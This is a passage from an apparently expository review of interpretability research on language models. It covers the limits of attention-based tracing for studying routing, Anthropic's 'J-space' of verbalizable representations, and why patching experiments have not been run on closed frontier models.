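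The method takes the attention patterns from the original run as given, so it can trace what a head passes on but cannot explain why the head reads from one position and not another. This limitation is particularly important for routing, because selection in the balanced copying networks depended almost entirely on where attention read from. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successful cases. These examples are evidence that such mechanisms exist in a production model, but they cannot show how common localised routing is.

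More recent work at Anthropic concerns information that several tasks can share. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes the J-space, a set of representations in Claude that the model can put into words. A commentary on that study, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

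According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Blocking the model's use of the J-space left ordinary conversation intact but removed what the company calls higher-order cognitive functions. J-space representations affect the answer even though they are smaller in magnitude than others, so a search for the largest signals could easily miss them, as it could the refusal gate.

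The France example shows that a model can use one piece of information for several tasks, but not what makes it retrieve the capital instead of the currency, which would be the routing step. A direct test would keep "France" fixed in two prompts and transfer only the signal for the requested task from one to the other.

None of these studies tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The largest model in Frank's comparison has 72 billion parameters, and the largest in the work on Qwen3-VL has 32 billion. Patching and ablation require access to a model's internal activations, so outside researchers can run these tests on open models but need the developers' help to run them on closed ones.
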